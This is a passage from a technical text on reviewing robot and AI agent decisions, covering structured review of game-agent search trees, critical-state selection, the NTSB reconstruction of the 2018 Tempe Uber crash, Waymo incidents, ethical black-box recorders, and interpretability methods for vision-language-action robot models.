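Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in precision only barely (p = 0.046). For each of the ten faults, a larger share of the structured group found it. Khanna and colleagues report that structured reviewers were on average almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio (5.889), which is larger than the ratio of the two groups' probabilities. For example, if 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault, the first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is six (40:60 against 10:90). Average recall was about three times as high in the structured group.

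This is still a large improvement, but the structured reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the available points. Most of their reports earned no points, sometimes because the reviewer had already reported the same fault. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour sessions were too short.

The structured group also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time. The experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effects of the questions, the row-by-row order and the labels. People whose labels referred to counting, the game or the AI's predictions tended to score higher, but they may already have been better reviewers.

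The researchers told participants that the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. They also trimmed the trees to parts that contained known faults. An overseer who has to approve a robot doesn't know whether it has faults, and the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the method would produce with a sound policy.

### What the developers found

Lam and colleagues describe a more open-ended search by five experts, three who had developed the software and two who had designed the agent. The experts spent about four hours on 13 games the agent had lost. They soon gave up on the early rounds, when a strong agent can recover from almost any mistake and all purchases had similar estimated values. They then looked at decisions made just before the estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and at decisions where the estimates varied widely between purchases.

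Reviewers found several basic errors in the agent's planning. In one planning tree, the agent predicted that a badly damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, it predicted that a purchase in the top lane would change the number of soldiers in the bottom lane. The agent also continued planning after a predicted state in which it had already lost, and gave itself some chance of winning from there.

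The health error was easy to describe in general terms, so the team wrote a script to search for it in every tree from six lost games. In four of those games, the agent had predicted a rise in health shortly before it lost. This is a good division of labour, because a person recognises a new kind of fault and a program then counts how often it occurs. But the team didn't report running the script on games the agent had won, so the result doesn't show that the error contributed to the losses. The team suggests that the agent needed more training with nearly destroyed bases, which it rarely saw late in training because by then it usually won.

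A longer game has too many decisions for a reviewer to examine each one. *Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, presents a visual tool that first charts the health of the bases, the size of the armies and the estimated chances of winning over the whole game. The reviewer uses these charts to choose a decision, goes through the prediction and description questions, and then opens the search tree.

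The researchers illustrate the tool with an imaginary reviewer examining a real game that their agent lost. The agent's bottom base begins to lose health at round 13, so the reviewer looks back to round 11. There, the agent had predicted that the enemy would buy one immortal, but the enemy bought nine marines. The agent then spent its money in the other lane. At round 13, the tree contains two purchases that differ by one marine, one with a 98.7% chance of winning and the other with a 0.5% chance.

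The last of these is the best evidence of a fault. The wrong guess about the marines is weaker evidence, since an opponent can choose a reply other than the one the search rates as most damaging. The example shows how someone could use the tool, but Tabatabai and colleagues do not report testing it with users.

### Choosing which moments to replay

A program can choose the moments for the reviewer. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for states in which the choice of action matters a lot. They compare the value of the best action with the average over all actions:

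C(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

Q has the same meaning as in VIPER's weighting, which uses the worst action instead of the average, and |A| is the number of actions. A state is critical if C(s) is above a chosen threshold. With invented values for the patrol robot, the calculation looks like this:

| Situation | Stop | Charge | Alert | Patrol | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.4 |
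| Obstacle close | 90 | 40 | 86 | 40 | 26 |
| Intruder, battery low | 89 | 90 | 89.5 | 88 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 10, the reviewer sees only the obstacle. The method leaves out the intruder fault, in the bottom row, because the network's estimated values for charging and raising the alarm are almost equal. The method selects states that are important according to the network's estimates, which may not be the states that matter to people. The reviewer has to notice that none of the replays shows an intruder.

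People don't seem to be good at noticing when a set of critical states leaves out an important situation. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants made-up sets of critical states for a policy that plays Pong. Trust fell sharply when a set included a wrong action. It did not fall when an important situation was missing, though participants who saw that set showed a weak tendency to take control more often.

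The main study used two networks that steered a simulated car along a highway. The researchers recorded 10,000 moments from each, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each group. Sixty people saw either these states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute drive, then said when they would take over from the car. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also gave the worse network lower trust ratings, but that difference was not significant.

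They were also less likely than the other groups to take over from either network. This extra trust may not have been justified, as the better network crashed once every 700 steps and the worse one once every 640. Some of these crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake.

How a program presents the moments also matters. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes clips that include the ten states before and the ten states after the chosen one for context. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that selects clips of different situations and fades each clip in and out, because viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part they were supposed to notice.

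A language model can summarise the recordings in words instead. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared such summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the program from the ASQ-IT study, in a test with 192 people. About three-quarters preferred the text, but it did not make them significantly better at identifying which of three videos showed the agent it described. People's preference for one kind of explanation is therefore poor evidence that it helps them understand the policy better.

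### Teaching a policy with mistakes

Reviewers who have seen a few examples of a robot's decisions still have to work out what it will do in other situations. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tests how well people can do this by asking them to predict actions in states that the examples left out.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried a technique from mathematics lessons, in which students find and correct a wrong answer. Participants watched demonstrations of two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that received a penalty for every step and an extra penalty for crossing mud. Between demonstrations, one group predicted the robot's path in a new grid, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong path, such as a shortcut through mud whose penalty outweighed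 the steps it saved, and had to explain the error and correct it. Narayan based the wrong paths on mistakes that people had often made in an earlier study.

Of the 39 participants, 30 came back a day or so later for a second test. The groups did not differ significantly in either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other got slightly worse, which Narayan takes as a sign that explaining helps people remember a policy. But this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct paths), and only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

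Judging by their written explanations, people who reasoned about penalties and rewards generally predicted the robots' paths better than those who copied earlier demonstrations. A teaching program might therefore help people by showing them what the robot is trading off, though those who reasoned this way may already have been better at the task.

### Video with a chat window

A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, including some researchers from the capture-the-flag studies, has built a review tool for people who work alongside an AI agent. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a person and an agent have 15 minutes to build a house in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can play synchronised videos from both points of view, with marks on the timeline where the agent made a decision.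 The person can also question the language model GPT-4 in a chat window next to the videos.

Suppose the agent kept chopping wood when the person already had enough. The person pauses the video at that point and asks which part of its plan the agent was following. The language model receives the question, the video timestamp, a description of the mission and the event log, but not the video. One of the two agents supplied with the tool runs on a coded decision tree, and its log includes the active branch, so the model can look up the answer and the person can check it. The other agent is controlled by a language model, and its log contains the conversation and the commands it gave, so an explanation of why it chose a command may be only a plausible guess.

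Gu and colleagues built the game environment and the tool but did not test whether the tool helps. They propose a study in which people would build three houses with an agent, with or without a review after each one. The researchers would introduce errors into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether people could identify the cause. Gu and colleagues also cite two earlier projects in which language models explained the logs of real robots and often made mistakes. Today's models are much stronger, but they still can't recover the reason for a decision if the log doesn't contain it.

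### From game states to sensor data

These methods work best when people can understand the agent's inputs and predictions. In Tug of War, the agent receives a list of soldiers, buildings and health values, and reviewers can check each one against the rules. Lam and colleagues warn that this becomes harder as agents work with data closer to raw perception, and especially when they plan in a "latent space", where each state is a list of numbers in an encoding the network learned.

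Some robots make predictions that people can check. If a patrol robot's software predicts that a person 3 m away will be 13 m away half a second later, the person would have to move at 20 m/s, which is faster than anyone can run. A reviewer could confidently reject that prediction. Because measurements are noisy, a script that searches for such errors needs a tolerance loose enough to ignore sensor noise but tight enough to catch real faults. If the software predicts only a list of 500 unlabelled numbers, the reviewer has no physical rule to check them against.

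The number of decisions is another obstacle. A game of Tug of War has at most 40, but a robot that chooses an action ten times a second makes 18,000 in half an hour. Khanna and colleagues had participants spend at least ten minutes on each decision. At that rate, reviewing the robot's half hour would take at least 3,000 hours. A robot's reviewers therefore need a selection of critical moments, even though it can leave out the fault they need to see.

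Continuous actions are less of a problem for choosing which moments to review. Huang and colleagues divided their simulated car's steering range into 200 steps and calculated the value of each. But a single steering control is a simple case. A robot arm with seven joints would have ten million combinations even with only ten steps per joint. The simulated car also received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to estimate from cameras and other sensors.

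An error in those estimates can mislead the reviewer as well as the robot. If a car's software mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag, every later step in its search may be reasonable, and a reviewer who sees only the software's version of the scene will find nothing wrong. The reviewer also needs the original camera footage, and may have to re-run the software on the recorded sensor data to find where the mistake began.

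## Replaying the logged inputs of the 2018 Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and had ample room to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and Uber later ran newer software on the recorded sensor data.

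An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

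### The last six seconds

Uber gave the investigators a summary of the logged data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors and the car had recorded. The investigators turned this material into a timeline, shortened here. "Lidar" is a laser scanner that measures distances.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
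| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
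| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car slowed by about 6 mph before hitting Herzberg. The log shows that the slowdown began because the software had planned, 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow for a right turn at the next junction. Someone who had only a video of the car might think it had reacted weakly to her.

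The account of the braking changed as the investigation went on. METRO Magazine, reporting the NTSB's early findings, wrote that the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed emergency braking, but could neither make emergency stops nor alert its operator. The final report gives the time as 1.2 seconds and says the software could do both, but only under narrow conditions.

Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's movements against a separate record kept by the Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. They had to rely on Uber for the labels and predicted paths, which the modules did not record.

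### How the software lost track of her

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. It used the label to assign goals. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could predict a crossing from their movement as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

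Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose someone is crossing the road at 1.4 m/s and the software measures their position ten times a second. After a second, it has a row of points leading across the road. If the label then changes, it can use only one point, which gives no direction or speed. The rule may have seemed sensible to its programmers, since a new label can mean that the tracker has jumped to a different object.

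At 2.6 seconds before impact, the label changed to "bicycle" and the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later, it had a little history again and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal of following the lane seems to have dominated this prediction, and the software had no goal for someone crossing in the middle of a block, so discarding the history was not the only problem. A longer history might have outweighed the lane goal, but there is no way to tell from the timeline.

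### The second without braking

The software defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during this second, but the software did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

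After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. Assuming it was already slowing at 1 m/s² for the turn, it would still have hit her at about 31 mph if it had begun braking immediately, within its limits, because deceleration that rises at 5 m/s³ takes over a second to reach 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives about 22 mph, a much less dangerous impact. But the software had its best chance to avoid her in the four seconds before the emergency began, when it was predicting the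 wrong path.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

### Running newer software on the recording

Uber changed all of these rules after the crash. The updated software kept an object's history when its label changed, could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. NTSB investigators asked what difference these changes would have made. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* in the public docket, Uber ran a simulation using the crash's sensor data and a September 2018 version of its software.

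Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

The docket therefore confirms that Uber used the recorded data, but not exactly how. The final report describes the test a little differently, as a simulation of the crash circumstances that included the pedestrian's known positions. Neither document explains how the simulator produced sensor data after the car began to brake, or mentions a control run in which the old software reproduced the logged decisions.

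The claim that the car would have stopped is still convincing because the margin is large. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s and had nearly 80 m left. Even at 3.5 m/s², half the permitted braking, it would have stopped in about 57 m. The new label is harder to verify because it depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduced the sensor data.

The test also can't show which change mattered, because the September version included all the changes above and others. To find out whether keeping the history would have been enough, Uber would have had to run the crash-night software with only that rule changed.

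### What an exact rerun needs

Playing back recorded decisions is enough for a structured human review. A rerun calculates the decisions again, so it needs everything that influenced them the first time:

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data with synchronised clocks | At 20 m/s, a radar clock that is off by 0.1 seconds puts the car 2 m from where the lidar does |
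| Software version, settings, map and sensor calibration | The new run may apply different rules, or put a pedestrian in the wrong lane |
| Network weights | A retrained network can label the same scan differently even if the rest of the program is identical |
| Internal memory | A rerun that starts 2.5 seconds before impact has no earlier position for the "bicycle" and predicts that it is stationary, when the log has it moving along the left lane |
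| Random seeds | Some planners try out randomly chosen paths, and a different starting number gives them different paths to choose from |
| Timing of each message and calculation | Uber's software gave priority to the most recent detection, so a late lidar scan could let another sensor decide the label |

The NTSB records that the crash car ran software version 2018.071.3p1. A tester who has all of these items should first rerun that version unchanged and compare its output with the log. If the two differ, any later difference between the old and new versions could come from the replay itself.

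Even a careful rerun can give different results from the original. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits through rounding. This is usually harmless, but it could change a close decision between "vehicle" and "other". In Uber's 2018 design, a change of label would also erase the object's history and change its predicted path. The alternating labels in Tempe suggest that some of these decisions were close.

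### When the new version brakes

Say a new version of a car's software starts braking earlier than the old one did. To keep the arithmetic simple, take a car travelling at 20 m/s that is 80 m from a pedestrian, and have the new version brake at 4 m/s². In open-loop replay, the software keeps receiving data from the night when the car did not brake:

| Seconds after braking starts | Distance and speed in the recording | Braking needed to stop in time | Distance and speed of a car that really brakes | Braking needed to stop in time |
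|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 m, 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 80 m, 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m, 20 m/s | 3.3 m/s² | 62 m, 16 m/s | 2.1 m/s² |
| 2 | 40 m, 20 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 48 m, 12 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 3 | 20 m, 20 m/s | 10.0 m/s² | 38 m, 8 m/s | 0.8 m/s² |

A real car that braked would stop after five seconds, 30 m short of the pedestrian, but in the open-loop replay the brakes seem to do nothing. By the third second, the software would have to brake at 10 m/s², above Uber's old emergency threshold of 7 m/s². If the new version still had the one-second delay, the replay would show it stop braking just before a collision, in a situation the real car would never reach.

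The first row is good evidence because the recording matches what the new version would have sensed until it acts differently. Closed-loop simulation corrects the distances in the later rows, but it has to generate lidar scans and camera images from positions the real car was not in at that moment, and model the brakes and the pedestrian. Inaccuracies in any of these simulated parts introduce new errors into the results.

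Volvo ran a similar simulation to find out whether its own emergency braking would have helped Herzberg. Its engineers used the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The simulated system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These results depend heavily on what the simulated pedestrian does. In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. But video from the car shows Herzberg looking over her shoulder towards it about a second before impact, and someone who sees a car braking hard might stop in front of it or step back. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested a real XC90 against a motorised dummy with a bicycle,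 and the car either missed it or slowed down significantly. That test used real sensors and brakes instead of modelled ones, but the dummy did not react to the car either.

Companies also use models to compare their software with human drivers. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB reports that the taxi was travelling at 17 mph before the collision, and the child had minor injuries. The Auto Wire's *NHTSA Investigates Waymo After Autonomous Vehicle Hits Child* reports Waymo's statement that the car had slowed to about 6 mph by the time of impact, and that its modelling suggests an attentive human might have hit the child at more than twice that speed. This is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. If the car and a human driver both brake at 8 m/s², a driver who starts braking less than a fifth of a second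 after the car does would hit the child at 12 mph.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

In another Waymo case that month, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, it sent a human remote assistant in Michigan a prompt, recorded in the car's log, that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

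In Tempe, investigators had to infer what went wrong in the software from a series of changing labels. In the bus case, the logged question and answer point directly to the immediate cause. Sensor data is not always enough for a replay. Without the assistant's reply, the replayed software might stop at the bus and wait, so the replay has to deliver that reply at the right moment, like any other input.

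An investigator with a working rerun could then change the reply to "Yes", or remove it, and see whether the car stays put. That would show how much the software relied on the assistant. To judge the assistant, the investigator would also need the images on the assistant's screen. If the stop arms were hidden or blurred, the display would have contributed to the mistake, as with the bare missile symbol the Patriot crew saw.

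### The ethical black box

Most robots record far less than a self-driving car. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to use robots around people without one.

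Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. It is a voluntary standard, separate from any legal duty to keep records. The recorder stores one entry that identifies the robot, one that describes the contents of the log, and a series of time-stamped entries about what the robot is doing. In simplified form, an entry from the patrol robot might read:

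```
time            02:14:06
battery         50
left wheel      0.00
right wheel     0.00
infrared 1      0.40
decision 0001   obstacle closer than 0.5 m
```

The draft also has fields for camera images, sound, and text commands and replies. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest ones.

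An investigator could play back these entries to see what the robot decided and, if recorded, why. But the draft requires only basics in the operational entries, such as the time and an error-checking code. Even the decision is optional, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and leave out most of what an investigator needs. A neural network that outputs only an action also produces no reason that could be recorded, and under the draft the reason is then left blank.

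Logs that follow the draft would rarely contain enough data for a rerun. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. At two-second intervals, the log of the patrol robot's collision with the trolley would have included only one of its four distance readings, too few to show when a new braking threshold would have taken effect. The draft also has no dedicated fields for network weights, random seeds or internal memory, and it makes the robot's version number optional.

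A manufacturer could choose shorter intervals and put the missing items in a free-form field. The suggested intervals are meant for robots slower than cars. Still, the draft specifies less data than some earlier descriptions of the idea. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that the black box record the sequence of internal states in a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, so that investigators could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

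*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) suggests that robots that respond to speech should record both the raw sound and the text that the speech recogniser produced. If a robot carries on after someone shouts "stop", investigators can then tell whether the recogniser got the command wrong or the controller failed to act on it. The same principle applies to a car's lidar scans and the labels its software derives from them.

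Even a sparse log can help investigators find the cause of an accident. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two staged accidents with a powered suit that helps its wearer lift boxes. Volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed the actors and read the suit's black box, which was designed to record twelve values once a second. In the more serious accident, the wearer dropped a box on himself and said the suit had stopped responding. All the data in the log had fallen to zero at that moment, so the investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the suit had lost power.

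The other accident was a scuffle in which a co-worker fell and accused the wearer of pushing him. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which supported the wearer. But a real fault, which the researchers had not planned, had stopped the black box from recording the muscle sensors that control the suit, so the investigators could not be confident. They recommended an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

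### From one accident to other situations

Replay works best for finding the cause of a particular action. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a method that tests whether one event caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. In a faithful rerun of the Tempe data, an investigator could keep the label at "bicycle" from 2.6 seconds before impact onwards. If the software then predicted in time that Herzberg would enter the car's lane, the change to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact was a cause of the crash.

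That result would apply only to a woman with a bicycle on one particular road. How far it extends to other situations depends on which part of the software failed. Programmers wrote the rule that discarded an object's history, so anyone who reads it can see that it affects every object whose label keeps changing, such as a person pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

The labels are harder to generalise from, especially if they came from a learned classifier. The timeline lists each label but not what in the lidar data produced it, so it doesn't show who else the software would have mistaken for a vehicle. To find that out, testers would have to try people with different clothes, loads and walking angles, and they would learn only about the cases they tried. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash.

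Uber's own rerun has this limitation too. Its engineers knew what had gone wrong in the crash and had six months to change the software before the September version. The new version's success on that recording is good evidence that they fixed the known failure, but much weaker evidence that the software would respond correctly to other pedestrians.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that such a fix may not work. In December 2025, the company recalled its software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. A year later, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus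 Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier evaluation happened after the update.

The update may still have partly worked. The evaluation began in October 2025, so most of the period it covered came after the update, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. To tell whether the new software is better, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses before and after the change. It would also need the logs of the later incidents, because some may have the same cause as the earlier ones and others, like the assistant's "No" in Austin, may not.

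## Robots run by large pretrained models

The software in the Tempe car had separate parts for labelling objects, predicting their paths and braking, so investigators could tell from its log which part had failed. Many newer robots instead run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For other robots, a language model writes the policy as a program. Researchers often test both designs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

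### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, has 2.9 billion weights. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe how it works:

1. A vision network turns the camera images into "tokens", lists of numbers that each stand for a patch of the picture.
2. A language model receives these tokens together with the instruction, such as "turn on the stove".
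3. The language model writes a few sentences about the scene and the next movement.
4. From the images, the instruction and its own sentences, it outputs ten actions at once. Each action is seven numbers that move, turn, and open or close the gripper.
5. The robot carries out the ten actions, and the cycle starts again.

Many VLAs skip the third step. Some, such as the 3-billion-weight π0.5, leave the movements to a separate network called an action expert.

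Reading DeepThinkVLA's weights at one per second would take 92 years. Engineers also can't easily replace a VLA with a small decision tree, because the VLA's inputs are pixels rather than a few named quantities.

Watching a VLA can be misleading too. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe one that reliably put the soup in the basket, but put it on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. VLAs trained on LIBERO succeed more than 90% of the time, but Grant and colleagues cite tests in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rate to 0% for two well-known models and to 38% at best for π0.5. A video of the soup landing on the floor doesn't show whether the network misjudged the basket's position or never used it.

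### Maps of which pixels mattered

A pixel map colours the camera picture by how much each part contributed to the action. One method uses attention, the weights with which the network mixes information from different tokens. *VLA-Trace* (2026) averages the attention that the action tokens give to each image patch, then measures how much of it falls on the object the robot should handle. If that object covers 10 of 256 patches and receives 40% of the attention, it gets about ten times as much as it would if attention were spread evenly. Other maps use gradients, which measure how much the action would change if an input changed slightly.

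*GRAF-VLA* (2026) applies a gradient-based method to the LIBERO benchmark, producing a map over each camera's picture. The main camera's map first highlights the basket and the objects the robot might pick up, then tracks the gripper and whatever it is carrying. The wrist camera's map settles on the target by step 30 and stays there while the arm grasps and carries it. At step 120, when the basket fills the view and the robot is about to let go, the map becomes weak and diffuse. The method also scores the words of the instruction. In a task from another benchmark, "faucet" scored highest at the start and "clockwise" afterwards.

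A map like this could expose a robot that is responding to the wrong object. But it shows only which pixels matter, not how the network uses them. A basket could be bright on the map because the robot measures where it is, or because the robot recognises it and then repeats a memorised movement. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps concentrated on grippers, handles and bowls as evidence of "high interpretability" and as an explanation of why its model works in new scenes. The maps can't support that explanation, because a model that had memorised where the handles are could produce the same maps.

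The maps can also mislead about location. *GRAF-VLA* notes that vision networks of this type store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own, so a bright spot on bare table may stand for something elsewhere. Engineers can also train a network to produce tidy maps. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows a standard model whose attention spreads over irrelevant background and a version trained with gaze data whose attention is sharp. When training targets a map's appearance, a sensible-looking map is weaker evidence of how the network chooses its actions.

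Hiding part of the scene is a more direct test. Grant and colleagues masked one region of the workspace for ACT, a small model that takes no instructions. ACT's success rate fell from 100% to 10% at passing a cube between two arms, and from 78% to 20% at an insertion task. The region clearly matters, though some of the drop may come from the mask, which makes the picture unlike the training images.

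### Finding named features inside the network

Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers that a layer of the network calculates while computing an action. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers. It represents each concept as a direction, a fixed pattern across many numbers.

Imagine a layer with only two numbers and three directions: "near the bowl" is (1, 0), "arm going down" is (0, 1) and "gripper closing" is (0.6, 0.8). If the layer outputs (0.6, 0.8), the gripper may be about to close, or the arm may be moderately near the bowl and going down. A program called a sparse autoencoder chooses between such readings. It rebuilds the activation x as a sum of directions uᵢ with strengths αᵢ, and learns directions that minimise

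‖x − Σ αᵢuᵢ‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

(leaving out a constant). The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises total strength. Both readings reconstruct the toy activation exactly, but "gripper closing" has a total strength of 1 and the alternative has 1.4, so the program chooses "gripper closing".

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use this method in a system called MIND, described in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They start with a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a direction after a concept if the concept is true nearly every time the direction is active, and they accept the name only if the concept is also true at least 90% of the time the direction is active in new episodes.

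Naming a direction in the network's activations after a movement shows only that the two occur together. To test whether the network uses the direction to control the robot, Ahmed and colleagues held it at a high value while the simulated robot ran. For 12 of 14 movement concepts in the model OpenVLA, the arm then made the named movement in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Holding random directions at a high value had little effect.

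Raising a feature in π0.5 moved the arm along the axis named in the feature's label, but in the opposite direction. Raising the "move in +x" feature cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, and argue that the label is still correct. Even so, an operator who used the label to correct the robot would push it the wrong way.

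MIND also raises an alarm when the named features depart from their usual pattern. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used the raw activations. A language model then writes a diagnosis from the features. If the gripper closes short of the bowl while "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the diagnosis is that the controller commanded the gripper to close too early.

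The alarms are much better than the diagnoses. The diagnosis was correct about the type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of 8 on a real arm putting a pot and lid on a stove. Ahmed and colleagues blame the concept list, which lacks some phases of the task. Policy graphs fail in the same way when a predicate is missing. The evidence for the alarms is weaker on the real robot. The best version caught 8 of 11 stove failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, but the main version's results were consistent with chance.

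Researchers disagree about how many features are general. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which at most one feature in ten was general and the rest responded to a few memorised scenes. They think that study lost information by averaging all the tokens in a frame. Grant and colleagues' results support this view. When they passed π0.5's activations through an autoencoder token by token, the robot still succeeded 81% of the time, but when they averaged the action tokens first, it succeeded 3% of the time.

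The main objection is that a feature can be present without affecting what the robot does. Grant and colleagues used each model's late layers to identify, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction it had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Switching off a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. A monitor that tracks only one of them could therefore miss the effects of the others.

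### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues also changed whole layers at once. They recorded activations while a robot did task A, then gave it the scene and instruction for task B and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. Over 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, the movements matched task A better than task B 99.6% of the time. The effect was much weaker in two other models, where the figures were 52% and 57%.

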